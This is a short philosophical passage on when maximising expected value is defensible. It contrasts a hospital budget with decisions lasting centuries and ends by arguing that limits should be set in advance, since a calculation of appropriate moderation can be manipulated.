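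Maximising is therefore defensible when the calculation includes every objective that might be right, with probabilities we have good reason to accept, and allows for how people and circumstances will respond. No other choice then has a higher expected value by our own estimates. For a hospital budget, we may come close enough to these conditions for the calculation to be useful. For decisions whose effects last centuries, we would need probabilities for objectives and effects that nobody has thought of, so Karnofsky's advice is harder to dismiss. Someone who calculates how much moderation is appropriate can also manipulate that calculation, which is a reason to set some limits in advance and keep to them.
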